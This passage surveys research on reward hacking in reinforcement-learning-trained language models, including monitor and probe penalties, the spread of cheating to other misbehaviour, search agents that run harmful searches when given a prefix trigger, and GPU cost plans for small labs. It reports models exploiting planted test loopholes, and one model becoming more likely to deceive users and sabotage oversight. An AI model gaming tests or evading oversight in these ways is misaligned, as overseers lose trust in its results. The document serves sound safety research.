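Imperfect monitors gave less predictable results. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, was right only 80% of the time during training, yet the penalty based on it kept cheating at 0%. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, one of three runs learned to cheat. Most runs either stayed near 0% cheating or ended at 40 to 60%, so comparing only one run of each method could easily have produced the wrong ranking.

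Two conference papers use the same model in similar environments. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* adds a medical conversation that partly rewards flattery, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also adds a biography-writing task.

The price of one run is a poor guide to the price of a project. In Wong's *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, a run with a probe cost about $60. Wong lists $7,025 for GPU rental and $884 for a judge model, a total of $7,909. The rental alone would pay for about 117 runs at $60.

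#### Whether cheating spreads

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute wanted to repeat an Anthropic result in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Anthropic's training methods and model weights aren't public, so the team used open models and contest problems with three planted loopholes.

In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them under most settings. In another version, the team first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the loopholes and didn't mention the loopholes in the prompt. The Olmo models still learned to cheat, but the GPT-OSS models did not.

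The spread to other behaviour was uneven. One 7B model misbehaved in 65% of attempts at a test called Frame Colleague, but in only 2.5 to 5.5% of attempts at the team's three other tests. The training documents made two of the models misbehave more even before any reinforcement learning. Researchers who didn't test the models at that stage would have attributed all of the misbehaviour to the reward.

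EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, got a mostly negative result. Its Qwen3 models learned to cheat very slowly in both single-turn and multi-turn training, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The team then switched to supervised training on 371 examples. After that, GPT-OSS 20B used unfamiliar exploits unprompted in about 25% of cases, compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen3 32B.

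A 4B model learned to cheat in Wong's study, while 8B and 14B models from the same family barely did here. The difference in loopholes probably explains much of this. Every problem in Wong's study has the same simple loophole, whereas EleutherAI's set has 26 kinds, some of them difficult, with hints disguised as specifications or error messages. An exploit that works on one of EleutherAI's problems may therefore be of little use on the next.

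#### Search agents that stop refusing

Yang and colleagues trained models to answer factual questions with a search tool, using no harmful examples. The trained models still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. But when the user told them to start with the sentence "I need to search for more information", they ran a series of harmful searches, while the original models often turned the request into a harmless one. The safety score of their searches was up to 68.6% lower than the original's for Qwen and 69.6% lower for Llama.

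The team's remedy changes the reward to

r = r_task − λ · max(0, h · d)

Here h is a list of numbers describing the original model's internal state at the point where the search begins. The team calculates the direction d once, before training. It points from the typical state for harmless searches towards the typical state for harmful ones. The penalty grows as a search moves in that direction, and λ sets its strength.

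The penalty restored the original level of search safety within 200 steps, with little loss of accuracy and 0.3% more GPU work. Penalizing a random direction had no effect. But the team tested the penalty only against the trigger used to find the problem, so an attacker who knows about the penalty might still get around it.

Each of the 16 combinations of model, algorithm and search tool was run only once, but the loss of safety appeared in all of them. *SafeSearch* (2025) also trains search agents with reinforcement learning, and rewards safety and usefulness together. *COMPASS* (2026) describes rewards for the safety of intermediate steps as underexplored in such agents.

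### Three budgets

Each estimate below is for one run and covers only GPUs. The estimates differ mainly because of model size, episode length and the kind of environment.

| | Games and simulated tools | 3B to 8B coding agents | Models near 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 to 5 GPUs | One server with 8 B200s | 8 to 64 GPUs |
| Episodes at once | 128 to 256 | 128 | 16 to 128 |
| Time | 0.5 to 4 h | 9 to 13 h | 4 to 40 h |
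| GPU cost | $1 to $60 | $450 to $650 | $450 to $10,000 |
| Claims it can support | How a reward reinforces a shortcut, and whether a penalty stops it | Whether simple exploits spread among agents in real repositories | Whether agents cheat on tasks they could often solve honestly |

#### Games and simulated tools

The smallest runs are single-turn. *prime rl*, the project page of Prime Intellect's framework, describes one in which a model with 0.6 billion parameters learns to reverse text in a few minutes on one consumer GPU. The page's next example is Wordle, a word-guessing game that takes several turns.

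A simple multi-turn game doesn't have to cost much more than a single-turn task. The answers in Wong's study could be up to 1,536 tokens long. A game with five turns of 300 tokens produces about as much text, so a run of the same size should cost roughly the same if the game responds instantly. It would cost more if the game used a simulated user that runs on a slow external service.

Search needs more memory than a game. Yang and colleagues' local search tool covers about 21 million Wikipedia passages and represents each as 768 numbers. At four bytes per number, the index takes up about 65 GB.

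This level suits studies of monitors, penalties and refusals. It can't show whether an agent would find a weakness in a real test suite, because the researchers wrote every action the environment allows.

#### Coding agents on one server

The best-documented example at this level is SWE-MiniSandbox, which replaces containers with lighter isolation and much smaller environment files. Yuan and colleagues trained on one server with eight B200 GPUs, using each of 1,600 tasks once. Each of the 100 steps ran 8 attempts at each of 16 tasks, or 128 episodes in parallel. This setup matches the running example but has twice as many episodes per step. The sandboxes shared 32 processor cores, or a quarter of a core each.

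Before reinforcement learning, the two base models went through supervised training on 5,000 successful transcripts from a larger model. The third model had already had similar training. The scores are the share of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that each model solved:

| Model | Before, SWE-MiniSandbox | After | Before, containers | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 5.8% | 9.2% | 5.2% | 8.6% |
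| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.0% | 11.8% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| SWE-Agent 7B | 13.4% | 16.8% | 13.4% | 16.4% |

The 3B model went from solving 29 tasks (5.8%) to solving 46 (9.2%). That is a small difference for one run, but all six runs improved by 3 to 5 points, so the gain is probably real.

Yuan and colleagues report times for individual episodes but not for the whole run. An average episode with the 3B model took 273 seconds including set-up, and grading took another 10. The agent had at most 300 seconds to work, so the slowest episode would take about 335 in all. One hundred rollouts would take 7.9 to 9.3 hours. If each weight update takes one to two minutes, the whole run would take 9 to 13 hours and cost about $450 to $650 at $6.25 per B200-hour.

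Small labs can skip much of the set-up work because SWE-MiniSandbox comes with an image containing the software and all 1,600 prepared tasks, a script for training the 3B model on one server, and the transcripts for supervised training.

The light isolation is a drawback for research on misbehaviour because it is less suitable for code that may be malicious, and an agent rewarded for tampering might well write such code. With ordinary containers, the 3B model learned about as much, but an average episode took about 100 seconds longer. Over 100 steps, that adds about 2.8 hours and $140, which is reasonable for better isolation in a study of tampering.

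RepoForge scored higher with a slightly larger model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 160 tasks for 40 steps, with up to 35 turns per episode. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 12.7% after supervised training to 17.4% after reinforcement learning. They don't report how many GPUs they used or for how many hours.

Training raised the model's score from 5.0% to 17.4% when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. With reasoning turned on, the untrained model already scored 17.8% on the same software. Training therefore made the faster mode about as good as the slower one, but the trained model didn't solve more tasks than the original could with reasoning.

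Supervised training was also essential, as reinforcement learning without it reached only 7.8%. A safety study at this level has to check the model before and after supervised training, because the model may have picked up habits from the transcripts.

#### Models near 35B

*slime coding_agent_rl* suggests that a model such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B can run on eight GPUs with a smaller batch and context. With 16 episodes per step and the middle cost estimate's 24 minutes per step, 100 steps would take 40 hours and cost about $1,260 on H100s, but would produce only 1,600 episodes. Running 6,400 episodes on the same eight GPUs would take 160 hours and cost about $5,050. The official 64-GPU recipe would finish them in 40 hours for about $10,100.

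Shorter episodes make this level much cheaper. Amazon's team trained a similar model on 16 GPUs, and a normal step in one of its experiments took about 161 seconds. One hundred such steps would take 4.5 hours and cost about $450 on B200s at the same market price. The main difference is episode length. Most of Amazon's runs allowed about 16,000 tokens after the prompt, whereas slime's recipe allows a context of 96,000.

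The larger model is also a much better agent. In Amazon's comparison of grading methods, the trained models passed 46 to 48% of attempts at held-out tasks. A model that often succeeds honestly has a real alternative to cheating, so its choice of whether to cheat is more informative.

### Whether weak agents can show the behaviour

Small models can learn a simple exploit. Prime Intellect saw this in a model with 1 billion parameters, and Wong in one with 4 billion. But in both studies the exploit took one step, and the model already used it occasionally before training. An agent in a code repository has to find a weakness, use it without breaking anything else, and finish within the limits. EleutherAI dropped Qwen3 4B from further study because the model missed many of the exploits.

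A weak agent can also cheat for a different reason from a strong one, because cheating is its only source of reward if it almost never solves the task. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the hidden word spread fastest when the visible rules were too hard for the model to satisfy. Golechha and colleagues got more consistent cheating after they switched to problems that a much stronger model solved only about 5% of the time. High rates of cheating in a 3B agent might therefore be poor evidence of how a model that could earn the same reward honestly would behave.

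If the 3B model solved each training task 5.8% of the time, as it did on the benchmark, all eight honest attempts at a task would fail 62% of the time. If one attempt in such a group cheated instead, the update would reinforce only the cheating. A team can reduce this problem by choosing tasks that its model solves in 20 to 80% of attempts, even if they are much easier than SWE-bench.

The time limit may hide other behaviour. With the 3B model, the agent's part of an episode averaged 248 seconds against a limit of 300, so many episodes probably reached the limit. If multi-turn training mainly improves recovery from errors, much of that improvement can't appear when the agent has so little time left to recover.

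Failing to find misbehaviour in a 3B or 8B agent is weak evidence that larger agents are safe. Misbehaviour that does appear in a small agent is more useful evidence, provided the same model behaves well when trained without the loophole.

### Two views of what is within reach

The costs support the optimistic view that lighter sandboxes and open recipes now let small labs do this research. Three runs without protection, three without the loophole and three with a countermeasure would cost about $4,200 to $5,700 at the middle level, less than Wong spent on single-turn training. Released code also helps others continue the work, and another researcher reports that Wong's results replicate.

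The five studies don't yet show that lighter sandboxes have made a difference to safety research. The cheapest studies trained on single answers, and the search study needed no sandboxes. SWE-MiniSandbox and RepoForge show that small coding agents can improve on one benchmark, but neither team studied misbehaviour. The equipment for a multi-turn safety study is available, but the five studies don't show whether such a study would produce a clear result.

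Of the three reasons to think small labs must leave the important questions to large labs (long steps, engineering work and weak models), long steps are the weakest, since a run at the middle level fits into a day. Engineering work is a stronger reason. Golechha and colleagues had a national computing cluster and a support team, and left out their training code because it depends on internal systems, though they provide instructions for using a public library instead. EleutherAI had trouble setting up software that supported two model families at once. One week of an engineer's time costs about as much as seven runs.

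Small labs can't answer some safety questions, mainly because they lack access to companies' models and training tasks. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes an o3-mini model that learned to cheat on tests during reinforcement learning. The model also became more likely to deceive users about its tools and to sabotage oversight, while a comparison model became less likely to do either. An outside lab can look for the same pattern in an open model, but it can't find out whether a company's own training tasks cause that pattern in the company's next model.

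Small labs are therefore best placed to study how a reward produces a known kind of cheating and which countermeasures prevent it. They should choose the smallest model that can solve a reasonable share of the tasks without cheating.

### A staged plan

A team can avoid most of the cost of a failed project by stopping it early. The plan below uses the middle level, with 128 episodes per step. Its thresholds are rough guides.

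| Stage | Episodes | GPU cost | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot without training | 1,600 | about $50 | The model can't use the exploit even when asked, or almost never solves a task |
| 10-step run | 1,280 | about $45–65 | Most groups have identical rewards, more than about 5% of episodes have no valid result, or the full set of runs would exceed the budget |
| First full run | 12,800 | $450–650 | Cheating has not increased by step 100 |
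| Eight more runs | 102,400 | $3,700–5,100 | The runs without protection disagree so much that three of each can't show a difference |

For the pilot, the team runs the starting model on 200 tasks, 8 times each, with the loophole in place. This measures the honest solve rate and how often the model finds the exploit by itself. About 100 more attempts, with a prompt that explains the exploit, show whether the model can use it. The team should also test the grader on good, empty and exploiting patches.

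The rate of unprompted exploits helps predict whether a 100-step run is long enough. In Prime Intellect's "Tuesday" test, 128 answers per step at a rate of 0.16% meant about one rewarded answer every five steps at the start. In Wong's study, 256 answers at 0.09% gave nearly the same frequency, if her batch size counts answers. Both models needed roughly 80 to 100 steps to learn the shortcut. If none of the pilot's 1,600 episodes contains an exploit, the true rate is probably below 0.2%, or at most about one exploit every four steps. A 100-step run might then end just as the behaviour begins.

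In that case the team can make the loophole easier to find, describe it in the prompt, or start with supervised training on examples of cheating. Each change also limits what the team can claim. After supervised training, for example, they can no longer claim that the model discovered the loophole because of the reward.

The 10-step run tests the system, so the team shouldn't expect to see misbehaviour yet. It shows how long a step takes, how many groups contain both successes and failures, and how often sandboxes fail, although ten steps can miss rare faults. The team can then estimate the price of all nine runs from measured times.

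The first full run should have the loophole and no countermeasure. If the model doesn't learn to cheat, a countermeasure has nothing to prevent, and the team can switch to supervised training, as EleutherAI did. The run should save checkpoints throughout, because cheating can disappear and return. In one of Golechha and colleagues' longer runs, a 32B model learned to cheat, its reward fell to almost nothing, and then it learned to cheat again.

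If the first run succeeds, the next two should repeat it with different random seeds before the team runs any comparison. If a countermeasure fails in one run out of three, a single test would miss the failure 67% of the time, and three tests would still miss it 30% of the time. A team that has only nine runs should test one countermeasure three times rather than three countermeasures once each.
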